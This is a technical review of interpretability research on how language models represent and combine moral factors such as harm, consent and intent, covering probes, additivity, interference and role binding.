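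Yu and colleagues partly addressed this with a further test. They steered models along a direction from authority to care and measured the effect on a questionnaire about Schwartz's basic values, after correcting for a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Moral psychology predicts that concern for others should rise and attachment to tradition and conformity should fall. Of 84 predicted changes, 64 went in the expected direction. The predictions overlap, since a third of them concern averages that include the others. Results also varied widely between models. All six value predictions held in all four Llama models, but none held in the base Mistral model.

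Reblitz-Richardson compared effects across foundations in the 7B model. Removing a foundation's direction disturbed the model's continuations for that foundation more than for the others, and adding it had the opposite effect. But the study did not compare these effects with those of random directions, and the largest effects came from additions far outside the normal range of activations. It is now fairly clear that the foundation directions can influence what a model writes, but the evidence that each one has a separate effect is weak.

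### Moral value in the wrong place

Models can also confuse moral value with other kinds of value. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences that vary independently in morality and number of grammatical errors. Some describe donating a kidney to a stranger and others describe selling counterfeit cancer drugs, with correct and garbled versions of each. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Another 68 sentences mention an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch, and the model has to rate what the object is worth.

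The table shows how closely each model's ratings followed the right standard and how closely they followed human ratings of morality, which should not have affected the model's ratings.

| Model | Grammar ratings: with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: with morality | Price ratings: with actual price | Price ratings: with morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
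| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.41 | −0.04 |

Qwen rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. It judged objects reasonably well by themselves, with ratings that had a 0.78 correlation with price. Moral content affected the models' other ratings, but their moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price and closely matched human ones, with correlations of 0.91 or above.

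To look for the cause, Cho and colleagues derived directions for the three kinds of value from other sentences. At one layer of Qwen, the test sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. They then intervened on the moral direction d:

h → h − α(d · h)d

Setting α = 1 removes the moral part of the activation h, and setting α = 2 reverses it. The moral ratings got worse, as expected, but Qwen's grammar ratings improved, and the correlation of its price ratings with actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. This is much stronger evidence of interference than any cosine, because removing one kind of value improved the model's ratings of another.

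The overlap is complicated, though, because the moral and price positions in Qwen's middle layers had a correlation of −0.80, the opposite sign from the correlation in its ratings. The problem may also be limited to weaker models. The newer commercial models in the study, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, distinguished morality from grammar in their ratings. OpenAI's and Google's embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, still mixed the two up, but they may not reflect how the companies' chat models work internally.

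### How directions can be separate and still get mixed up

The foundation studies find mostly distinct directions, while Cho and colleagues find heavy conflation. Both can be true of the same model because a cosine compares only the two directions, while the correlation between sentences' positions along them also depends on how widely the sentences spread.

Suppose the moral direction is (1, 0) and the grammar direction is (0.26, 0.97), so their cosine is 0.26. Suppose sentences vary independently along the two axes, but four times as widely along the first. A sentence's grammar score is 0.26 times its first number plus 0.97 times its second. Because the first number varies more, the moral and grammar scores have a correlation of 0.73.

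A trained probe can correct for the overlap, here by using the weights (0, 1), if its training sentences vary in the right way. The model itself has to use whatever weights it learned, which may be closer to (0.26, 0.97). A probe for grammar could therefore be 100% accurate on a model whose own grammar ratings depend heavily on morality, so we should expect high probe accuracy whether or not the model mixes up the concepts.

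The directions for the moral foundations are distinct enough for a model to read each foundation separately. The activation steps for different foundations have an average cosine of 0.41. At that value, correcting a probe for the overlap between two foundations increases the effect of noise by about 10%, if the noise is equal in all directions. Cho and colleagues' design could test whether models do read the foundations separately, which is a question about behaviour. A researcher could write stories in which betrayal and suffering vary independently, then check whether a model's ratings of the betrayal change with the suffering.

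### From foundations to intent and consent

None of these four studies varies consent or intent while keeping the act the same, so they bear on those factors only by analogy. The analogy is weaker than it looks because descriptions of cruelty and betrayal use distinctive words, which a probe can detect at the first layer. Descriptions of an operation with consent and one without can differ only in the words "agreed" and "refused", and "refused" doesn't establish a lack of consent, since the patient may have refused something else.

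Consent is also easy to confuse with the verdict. If a researcher trains a consent probe only on stories about cutting, every story without consent also describes a wrong, so a wrongness probe would score just as well. The uninvited look from the mole table separates the two because it lacks consent but isn't wrong. A consent probe should group it with the unconsented operation, while a wrongness probe should group it with the permissible acts.

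Intent needs a similar check, because a model may have learned people's tendency to infer a bad state of mind from a bad outcome. The stories should include both deliberate and accidental cases of help and harm. If a supposed intent direction scores accidental harm higher than deliberate help, it is at least partly tracking how bad the events are.

Cushman's 64 stories already separate intent from outcome, but they would be a small training set. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on the same number of texts, and redrawing the training pairs at random produced directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones. The stories would be more useful for testing probes trained on other data.

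## How factor representations combine inside the model

A model with separate directions for harm and missing consent can still misinterpret a story that contains both. Whether it does depends partly on how its activation for the two factors together relates to its activations for each factor alone.

### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a model represents each concept as a direction and each text as a weighted sum of such directions:

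h = b + z1·a1 + z2·a2 + …

Here h is the activation, each a is a concept's direction, each z is how strongly that concept is present, and b is a constant. The idea became popular in 2013 through work on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen".

The hypothesis makes two claims, that concepts have directions and that their contributions add up. A probe for a single factor only tests the first. Testing the second takes all four cells of a table like the mole table:

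r = h(cut, no consent) − h(cut, consent) − h(look, no consent) + h(look, consent)

If the contributions add, the remainder r is zero. In practice r is never exactly zero, because any four stories also differ in wording. Researchers therefore have to compare the length of r with the size of the differences they get from rewording a story without changing its factors.

A large remainder can reflect an interaction between factors that the verdict depends on, so it isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose cutting moves the activation by (1, 0, 0), missing consent moves it by (0, 1, 0), and the two together add a further step of (0, 0, 1), which represents a wrong. That further step is the remainder. We might expect small remainders in layers where the model has only detected the factors, and larger ones in layers where it has begun to compute a verdict.

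A concept may also need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and do the same with the months of the year. Changing an activation's position on the circle changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. This is evidence against every concept lying along a single line, but contributions can still add if each value of a concept has its own vector. Consent may well need more than one direction. Eager agreement, reluctant agreement, agreement under threat and refusal don't obviously lie along one line, and a probe trained only on clear agreement and clear refusal would not reveal the other directions.

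### Why generalization might require additivity

Most evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from looking for directions and finding them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, instead ask what a model must look like if it generalizes to every combination. They take a fixed network that turns inputs into activations, and linear probes that read each concept from the activations. They then make three demands:

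- For every combination of concept values, some activation makes all the probes give the right answers at once.
- Probes trained on any permitted subset of the combinations are right about all of them.
- Probes trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every input.

For concepts with two values each, they prove that the activation must then be a sum of one contribution per concept, and that the step between a concept's two values must be at right angles to the step for every other concept. The proof covers training subsets that consist of either one more than half of the combinations, or a single combination plus those that differ from it in exactly one concept. With two yes-or-no factors, both descriptions mean any three of the four combinations.

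The mole table can show where the right angles come from. If a probe can separate its training cases perfectly, gradient descent gradually moves its boundary to the position that leaves the widest gap on both sides. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that cutting moves the activation by (1, 0) and missing consent moves it by (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6 between the steps. A researcher trains a probe for cutting on three cells, leaving out the agreed operation. The three cells are one cut, at (1.6, 0.8), and two looks, at (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The widest gap puts the boundary where the first coordinate is 1.1. The agreed operation is at (1, 0), so the probe misclassifies it as a look.

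The table gives each held-out case's distance from the boundary for three angles between the steps. A negative distance means the case is on the wrong side.

| Held-out case | Right angle | Cosine 0.26 | Cosine 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look with consent | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Look without consent | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| Cut with consent | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| Cut without consent | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

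Only right angles give the same boundary whichever cell is missing. But with a cosine of 0.26, the probe still classifies every held-out case correctly, though with a smaller margin in two of them. In this example, mistakes begin when the cosine exceeds 0.5. A model can therefore give correct answers with some overlap. Exact right angles are needed only for the third requirement, identical probabilities, which Uselis and colleagues themselves call an idealization.

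The theorem shows when probes for "cut" and "consent" can read both factors correctly in a new combination, but it does not cover verdicts or binding. As the paper acknowledges, a list of concept values does not specify which attribute belongs to which object. The theorem also assumes that researchers retrain the probes on many different subsets while the network stays fixed, whereas developers train a real network once on whatever data they have.

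A second result is that an activation needs at least k numbers for linear probes to read k concepts correctly in every combination, however many values each concept has. OLMo-2 1B has 2,048 numbers per activation, so it could represent at most 2,048 concepts this way. It probably has to represent many more than that, and moral factors have to share the space with all the others.

Uselis and colleagues looked for the predicted structure in three families of vision models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. One of their data sets, dSprites, has images of simple figures that vary in shape, size, colour, rotation and position. They estimated the contribution of "square", for example, by averaging the activations for all images with squares. After removing information unrelated to the concepts and rescaling so that no direction dominated, they calculated how much of the variation in the activations these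 contributions explained when added together.

The sums explained 40–60% of the variation in trained models, compared with 12–42% in the random baseline. The average cosine between steps for different concepts was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Probes trained on 10% of the concept combinations were better at recognizing concepts in other combinations when the model's activations were more additive.

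Additivity correlates with generalization in these models, but their representations are far from fully additive. The comparison is also between existing models that differ in many other ways, so better training might produce both additivity and generalization without one causing the other. Images of shapes are an easy case for addition because a square's position doesn't depend on its colour, whereas the importance of consent changes with the act.

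### Cross-condition generalization and parallelism

Neuroscientists use two measures to test whether a group of neurons represents something the same way under different conditions. *Cross-condition generalization* is the accuracy of a probe trained under some conditions and tested under others. *Parallelism* is the cosine between the steps that the same change produces under different conditions. To measure cross-condition generalization for consent, a researcher could train the probe on cuts and test it on looks. To measure parallelism, they could compare the step from consent to no consent in each row of the mole table. If the contributions add, the two steps are identical and parallelism is 1.

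In the three-dimensional example, removing consent shifts the representation by (0, 1, 0) for looks and (0, 1, 1) for cuts, because only the cut becomes wrong. The parallelism between these shifts is about 0.71. A probe trained on looks transfers perfectly to cuts, but one trained on cuts places the uninvited look exactly on its boundary, because it weights wrongness as heavily as missing consent. Testing transfer in both directions can therefore show whether a consent probe also responds to wrongness.

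Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied both measures to Llama and Qwen models playing a learning game. On each turn, the model sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and answers "left" or "right". It then learns whether it has won $25, $5 or nothing. The game switches without warning between two hidden sets of rules, and each switch reverses all the correct answers. A player who understands this can tell from one mistake that the answers for the other words have changed too.

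The correct answer is a pure interaction between the word and the rules. "Baf" calls for one answer under the first rules and the opposite answer under the second, so neither the word nor the rules alone favour either answer. Dancy describes this kind of reversal in reasons, where the circumstances change instead of the rules.

Zeng and Wang split the sessions by whether a model did better than chance immediately after its first mistake, then compared how the model represented the hidden rules in the two groups.

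| Measure for the hidden rules | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe accuracy | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy on words not used to train the probe | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Parallelism across words | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The representation of the words hardly differed between the two groups of sessions, with parallelism of 0.95 and 0.97. In the successful sessions, however, the representation of the rules depended less on the current word. The model seems to have kept words and rules fairly separate in these sessions and combined them into a non-additive answer later. This supports the idea that a model can represent moral factors additively and still judge them by a rule in which they interact.

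Two training experiments also linked parallelism to inference. In the first, fine-tuning on other sequences from the game raised the share of sessions in which the models drew the inference from 16.2% to 76.1%. Parallelism for the rules rose from 0.48 to 0.64, though the training didn't directly reward it. In the second, Zeng and Wang trained the models only to make their steps more parallel, without practice at predicting the game, and the share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%. Making the steps parallel in the higher layers raised accuracy just after the first mistake by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 5 points in the lower layers.

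This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the geometry and the answers improved. But to calculate which steps should be parallel, they had to sort the turns by which hidden rules applied. The training therefore also gave the models information about the rules, which may explain some of the improvement. A control that made the steps equally parallel but sorted the turns by something irrelevant would help separate the effect of the geometry from the effect of that information.

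Even in successful sessions, parallelism was only about 0.5, so models can evidently draw the right inference with a representation that is far from additive. The made-up words also avoid a difficulty with moral factors, since a model has many earlier associations with "refused" and none with "baf".

### Predicting errors from interference

A language model can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, because only a few concepts are relevant to any one text. The directions that represent the concepts then can't all be at right angles. In principle, a later layer can still recover the active concepts exactly, even if their directions are close together, but only with an ideal decoder and no noise. Otherwise, the concepts can interfere with each other.

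*Adversarial Concept Search* proposes that this is a common reason for models to fail on new combinations, and that researchers can predict the failures from the angles alone. For a set S of active directions, its measure of compositional interference is:

CI = the largest value, over i in S, of (1/|S|) × the sum over j ≠ i of |cos(ai, aj)|

For each direction, the formula adds up its overlaps with all the others, ignoring their signs. It then divides the largest total by the number of directions.

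If cutting and missing consent have a cosine of 0.6, as before, the score for these two directions alone is 0.6 / 2 = 0.30. Suppose a third direction, for the clinic, has a cosine of 0.2 with cutting and −0.1 with missing consent. The absolute cosines then total 0.8 for cutting, 0.7 for missing consent and 0.3 for the clinic, so the score is 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27. The score falls even though cutting and missing consent overlap as much as before, so scores are easiest to compare between combinations with the same number of parts.

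The researchers first tested the idea on SCAN, an artificial command language. They trained small Transformers on between 4% and 80% of the commands and represented each word by its average activation. In all 13 settings where they compared interference with simple statistics of the training data, the models were somewhat less likely to get a command right when it had more interference (correlations from −0.04 to −0.28). In 11 of these settings, interference was a better predictor than how often the words occurred, separately or together.

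The researchers also trained copies of one network on the same commands from different random starting points, and kept 75 for comparison. If interference inside a network causes its errors, the network's own angles should predict those errors better than another copy's angles do. They were only slightly better. When the 75 sets of angles were ranked from worst to best predictor, a network's own set came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. Most of what the angles predict therefore seems to be common to networks trained on the same data. This is compatible with interference, since the copies may have similar angles, but the training data could also make certain words both similar and hard to combine.

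The researchers also tested two-step questions from Khandelwal and Pavlick's data, keeping only those for which a model could answer both simpler questions. They took one activation from "author of *1984*" and another from "birth year of George Orwell", and used the angle between them to predict whether the model could give the birth year of the author of *1984*. In Llama-3.2 3B, the correlation between interference and a correct answer was −0.21. Ranking the questions by likely error scored 0.873 on a standard measure, compared with 0.784 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Results were similar in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5 14B, with correlations of −0.15 and −0.21.

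When the researchers grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was about −0.86, but averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individual questions. Across individual questions, the correlation was −0.21, which means that interference accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether the model gets a question right. Interference can help researchers choose which questions to test first, but it leaves most of the errors unexplained.

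The third test treated a fact and a language as the two parts. A model may complete "the capital of Spain is" correctly in English but fail in another language. For each of ten languages, the researchers estimated a set of directions from ordinary text and measured their overlap, or interference, with the activation for the English fact. In Llama-3.2 3B, higher interference was associated with more errors in every language, with correlations from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch. In two other models, the measure did better than a random order in 19 of 20 cases.

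The one exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B. The paper suggests that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may store some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining them with a language. The same could easily happen with moral factors. If surgery without consent appears so often in a model's training data that the model represents it as a single concept, the angle between "surgery" and "no consent" may have little effect on its verdict. Interference would then matter mostly for combinations that are rare in the training data.

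### Moral dilemmas and their parts

None of these experiments uses moral concepts. The closest moral evidence comes from Reblitz-Richardson, who tested whether the direction for a dilemma between two moral foundations is made up of the directions for those two foundations. For each of the 15 pairs of the six foundations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 dilemmas, such as the one about the nurse and the unapproved painkiller, each with a neutral counterpart. A probe for each pair of foundations learned to tell the dilemmas from their counterparts. The probes averaged 94.2% accuracy at the best layers, but each was tested on only about four dilemmas and their counterparts.

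The weights of each probe give a dilemma direction d of length 1. The two foundation directions, which come from separate probes on simpler sentences, span a plane. The *subspace score* S is the squared length of the part of d that lies in this plane:

S = ‖projection of d onto the plane‖²

S is 1 if d is an exact sum of the two foundation directions and 0 if d is at right angles to both. This is less strict than a test of additivity, because any mixture of the two directions scores 1, including mostly care with a little authority, or even care minus authority.

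A random direction would score about 0.001, but that comparison is too easy because all six foundations partly share a direction, and any moral text will have some of it. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also compared each dilemma with the planes of foundations it doesn't involve, for example a dilemma between care and authority with the plane for fairness and sanctity.

| Model | Own foundations | Other foundations |
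|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.118 | 0.044 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| OLMoE | 0.118 | 0.045 |

These figures come from the best layer for each dilemma type, so they are somewhat too high. Averaged over all layers of the 1B model, the scores are 0.091 and 0.039. The difference of 0.052 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.037 to 0.069, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

A second test compares the dilemma directions with each other, without using the foundation probes. Of the 105 comparisons, 60 are between dilemmas that share a foundation, such as care against fairness and care against loyalty. At layer 13 of the 1B model, where the difference was largest, these pairs had an average cosine of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for pairs with no foundation in common. Differences this large almost never arose when Reblitz-Richardson randomly shuffled the labels 10,000 times. The real difference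 was positive at every layer.

A dilemma's direction is therefore probably related to its foundations, but the relation may come from shared subject matter. Dilemmas about authority are likely to mention bosses, rules and orders, and so are the simpler sentences about authority. A model that detected only these topics would pass both tests.

### What the rest of the direction contains

About 88% of the dilemma direction in the 1B model lies outside the plane spanned by its two foundations. Adding the other four foundations raises the share of the direction accounted for only from 0.091 to 0.109, averaged over layers. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the remainder encodes features of the conflict, such as tension between the two sides, and that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment".

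The results don't show that the remainder represents conflict, because the remainder is whatever the chosen directions fail to explain, and conflict is only one possible source. The paper attributes most of the remainder to text style in one paragraph and to conflict in the next. The foundation sentences are short statements, while the dilemmas are small stories in which somebody does one thing because of another. Before projection onto the moral directions, the six foundation directions group together, apart from the dilemmas. This grouping disappears after the projection, which is consistent with a difference in style.

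Noise lowers the score too. Suppose two foundation directions are at right angles and the true dilemma direction is exactly their sum, so that the true score is 1. With few training texts, all three estimated directions will be off. If each has a cosine of 0.6 with the true one, and the errors are unrelated, the measured score will be about:

0.6² × 0.6² ≈ 0.13

This is close to the 0.118 that Reblitz-Richardson measured. Nobody knows whether 0.6 is right, because the paper doesn't estimate a *noise ceiling*, the highest score its method could produce if dilemmas were perfectly additive.

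The paper checks how stable the directions are. For each dilemma type, it redraws the 16 training pairs at random, allowing repeats, trains a new probe and compares its direction with the original. In 239 of 240 cases, the average cosine was above 0.7. But the redrawn pairs come from the original 16, so the two directions share much of the same noise. Even if a direction were the average of 16 unrelated random vectors, an average redrawn this way would have a cosine of about 0.72 with it. A trained probe isn't quite an average, but passing this check is weak evidence that a direction is close to the true one.

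The earlier comparison with the psychologists' vignettes gives a rough idea of how much the choice of texts matters. In the 7B model, the two directions for each foundation had a cosine of at most 0.21, so they shared at most 0.21², or about 0.04, of their variance. By comparison, the score of 0.09 for dilemmas in the same model doesn't look low. The vignette comparison isn't a proper noise ceiling, since it had only five vignettes per foundation and used a different method for finding directions. Still, the gap also appears between the two directions for care, so it isn't good evidence that dilemmas contain something beyond care and authority.

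The ratio between the two columns of the table is more informative than either score, because unrelated noise reduces both in the same proportion. If dilemma directions were exact sums and every pair of foundation directions had a cosine of 0.26, the right plane would score 1 and a wrong one about 0.17, a ratio of almost 6. The measured ratio in the 1B model is 2.7. But noise also makes the foundation directions look less alike than they are, and if their true cosine were 0.44, exact sums would also give a ratio of 2.7. So these results fit partial additivity, but they don't rule out full additivity with a lot of noise in the measurements.

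The other argument for unresolved tension is that both foundations contribute about equally to the part of the dilemma direction within the plane. The average balance was 0.486, and Reblitz-Richardson takes 0.5 to be perfect. But texts that mention both foundations should produce this result whether or not the model has already decided between them, because a probe that separates dilemmas from neutral texts detects what the dilemmas are about, and its training labels contain no verdicts.

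Two more sets of stories would help identify what the remainder represents. One would describe trade-offs with no moral content, such as choosing between a cheap train and a fast one. If the remainder also appears in these stories, it represents trade-offs in general. The other set would describe cases where two foundations agree, such as when someone breaks a promise by hurting a child. The remainder does not depend on conflict if it appears in those cases too. Probes trained on one-foundation stories written in the style of the dilemmas would show how much of the remainder is due to style.

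Even with these additions, the design would not strictly test additivity. A strict test needs versions of the same story with neither factor, each factor alone, and both, but Reblitz-Richardson's data use different stories for the single foundations and the pairs. Each dilemma probe was also trained on the combination it was tested on, so no combination was held out.

### From a moral cosine to a prediction of errors

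The foundation probes in OLMo-2 1B have an average cosine of 0.26, which suggests that the foundations may interfere with one another. However, this average should not be used in the formula from *Adversarial Concept Search*, which would give 0.26 / 2 = 0.13 for two active foundations.

The formula concerns overlap in the activations, but a trained probe can correct for that overlap, so its weights may look more separate than the activations are. At the first layer of the 1B model, the average cosine was 0.22 between probe weights and 0.41 between the average changes in activation from neutral to moral sentences.

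The second reason is centring. Activations for similar kinds of text form clusters, and two activations from the same cluster can have a high cosine only because of what the whole cluster shares. *Adversarial Concept Search* therefore subtracts each cluster's average before measuring angles. For two-step questions in Llama-3.2 3B, this reversed the correlation between interference and correct answers, from +0.18 without centring to −0.21 with it. Within each type of question, more overlap went with more errors. Pooling the types hid this pattern because they also differed in difficulty and typical overlap.

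Centring could remove the overlap between the moral foundations. Suppose six directions all have the same cosine c with each other. If we subtract their average from each, the cosine between any two of the resulting directions is −0.2, whether c was 0.26 or 0.8. The formula ignores the sign and gives every pair a score of 0.1. So if all moral texts count as one cluster, the score doesn't depend on how much the foundations originally overlapped. If each foundation counts as its own cluster, centring removes most of what distinguishes the foundations. A researcher has to choose the clusters before looking at the errors, because otherwise the choice can produce almost any answer.

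A score of 0.13 also has no fixed meaning, since the measure ranks combinations within one model, and the paper avoids comparing raw scores between models of different sizes. To use the measure for moral factors, a researcher would collect activations for many single factors from one model, centre them, rank the possible pairs by interference and check whether the model makes more mistakes on the highest-ranked pairs. As in other tests of moral composition, the check should include only combinations on which people largely agree and factors that the model recognises when they appear alone.

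## Keeping track of who intended, who consented and who was harmed

Ana agrees to an injection and Ben refuses one. A nurse then injects Ana in one story and Ben in another. Both stories contain an agreement, a refusal and an injection, but only injecting Ben is wrong. Swapping who agrees and who refuses gives two more stories.

| | The nurse injects Ana | The nurse injects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana agrees, Ben refuses | permissible | wrong |
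| Ana refuses, Ben agrees | wrong | permissible |

An additive score with a cutoff gave all four correct verdicts for the mole table, but it cannot do so for this table. Each of its rows and columns contains one permissible story and one wrong one. Whatever amounts the rule assigns, the scores of the two permissible stories therefore add up to the same total as those of the two wrong ones, so no cutoff can separate the two pairs.

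A single factor, "the injected person agreed", would only move the interaction into detection, as "unconsented intrusion" does. To detect this factor, the system would still have to bind each decision to a person and check who received the injection.

Intent raises the same problem. Suppose Carla wants to hurt a patient, Dana wants to help him, and Dana's injection accidentally makes him ill. People judge how wrong an act is mostly by the agent's own beliefs and wishes. A model that represents only that someone meant harm and someone caused it could easily classify Dana's act as wrong.

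### Tensor products

Paul Smolensky proposed a general way to represent who fills which role in 1990. Each role, such as "consenter", has a vector, and so does each filler, such as Ana. Multiplying every number in the role's vector by every number in the filler's gives a grid of numbers called their *tensor product*. The sum of the grids for all the role-filler pairs represents the whole situation.

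Let the consenter role be (1, 0), the refuser role (0, 1), Ana (0.6, 0.8) and Ben (0.8, −0.6). Simply adding these four vectors gives (2.4, 1.2), whoever agreed. The tensor products give different grids:

| | Ana agrees, Ben refuses | Ana refuses, Ben agrees |
|---|---|---|
| First row | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Second row | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Multiplying each row by the matching number in the consenter's vector and adding the results gives the vector for the person who agreed. In the first story, this is 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0 × (0.8, −0.6), which is Ana's vector. If the role vectors overlap, the result is a mixture. For example, if the refuser's role vector were (0.6, 0.8), the same calculation would give Ana's vector plus 0.6 times Ben's. Interference can therefore affect roles as well as factors.

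The verdict also requires checking whether the person who consented is the person who was injured. Multiplying their two vectors number by number and adding the products gives 1 if they are the same person and 0 if they are not. A linear probe can't multiply the two vectors together, because it only multiplies activations by fixed weights. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, therefore included a quadratic probe, which can multiply activations by each other, in their tests of binding.

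Tensor products also take up a lot of space. Ten roles with fillers of 200 numbers each would need 2,000 numbers, almost a whole activation in OLMo-2 1B.

### Binding vectors

Language models can also bind by addition, because they compute a separate activation for each word or piece of a word. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lives in. They proposed that the model adds matching tags, called *binding vectors*, to the activations for "Alice" and "France", and a different matching pair to the activations for "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

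To test this, they estimated the difference between the first and second tags from 500 samples and used it to swap the tags in LLaMA 30B. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the text.

| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
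| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both sets restored the original matches. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

When the two tags were too close together, binding failed and accuracy fell to about 50%. The tags also transferred between tasks, though unevenly. In a version with three people, the task's own tags gave 88% accuracy, tags from a task about fruit gave 80%, and random ones gave 31%. Tags from a task with short biographies gave only 47%. The attributes in the biographies were several tokens long, as descriptions of consent often are. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a mechanism other than binding vectors.

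If models bind consent in this way, averaging activations over a text could erase the binding. Suppose "Ana" and "agrees" carry tag 1, while "Ben" and "refuses" carry tag 2. If Ana refuses and Ben agrees instead, the average stays the same, because it still combines the same four words and two copies of each tag. Reblitz-Richardson's probes used averages of this kind. Real activations also contain information from earlier words, so some of the binding may survive. Even so, a probe on averaged activations could miss a binding that the model represents.

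### Longer lists

Keeping track of only two people is an easy case. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 entries, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". The model was asked what Tim loves. Before it retrieved the answer, the researchers replaced its activation at the last token with one from a different list. In that list, Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about her. The model's new answer shows what information the replacement activation contained.

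| What the activation contains | New answer |
|---|---|
| A position, "second in the list" | jam |
| The person in the question, "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the answer, "pie" | pie |

Models used all three kinds of information. With 20 entries, position almost completely determined the answers at the start and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of them. Many of the remaining answers came from entries near the right position. A formula combining the three mechanisms matched the answer probabilities of Gemma-2 2B with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every entry as equally likely. The pattern was consistent across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

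When they added about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the entries, the positional information nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first entry. If models handle consent in the same way, a model reading a record of 20 patients' decisions may attribute to a patient in the middle the decision of someone listed nearby. It could make this mistake even if it judges every two-person story correctly.

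### Who knew what

A nurse who never heard Ben refuse is less to blame than one who did, so a model also has to track who knows what. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using stories in which two characters each fill an opaque container with a drink. The model had to say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if the character couldn't know.

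Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3 70B labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. It copies the character's and container's labels to the drink, and later to the end of the question. Attention, the operation that fetches information from earlier words, then finds the drink with matching labels. They call this mechanism a *lookback*. Attention measures a match by multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the products, much like the check on whether the consenter and the injected person are the same.

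In one experiment, the original story mentioned beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer was coffee. The researchers replaced the activation at the last token with one from another story, where tea came first and was the correct answer. When they made the replacement between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the activation evidently encoded the drink's position rather than its name. After layer 56, the same replacement produced "tea".

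The model tracks who can see whom in a similar way. When a story included a sentence stating that a character couldn't see the other's actions, the model answered "unknown". The researchers then replaced the activations for that sentence with ones from a story in which the character could see. Doing this between layers 10 and 23 made the model name the drink. Between layers 24 and 31, they also had to replace the activations for the question, because by then the model was matching information in the two places.

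Each experiment used 80 examples that the model already answered correctly, so the results explain its successes but don't show how often it fails. The stories have only two characters, and they test the model on what the characters believe, not what they intend.

### Two bindings on one word

Sentence structure can also make binding fail. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave models the text "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks" and asked what Bob prepares. The first sentence doesn't mention food until the end, so the model has to connect the word with both people at once. Open-weight models did little better than chance, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 also struggled, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do it.

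Bogdan and Lindsey also studied how Qwen3-32B represents a series of characters. At the end of each sentence about one character, a probe could read both that character's trait and the previous character's, along largely separate directions. The model used the information about the previous character to answer questions such as who came after Alice, but not to say who was tall, although that information contained the answer. A probe can therefore find the right binding in a place where the model doesn't use it to answer the question being asked.

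"Ana accepts, and Ben refuses, the injection" has the same difficult structure as the sentence about food. A model that misjudges a story containing this sentence may still represent consent correctly, so researchers should also test it on a version of the story that splits the sentence in two.

### Swapping the roles

The most direct test of binding swaps two people's roles while keeping the words the same. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared "The lawyer saved the author" with "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning, and "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles. In all four models studied, the activations for the original sentence were closer to those for the reversed sentence than to those for the passive one. People judged the passive sentence to be more similar to the original.

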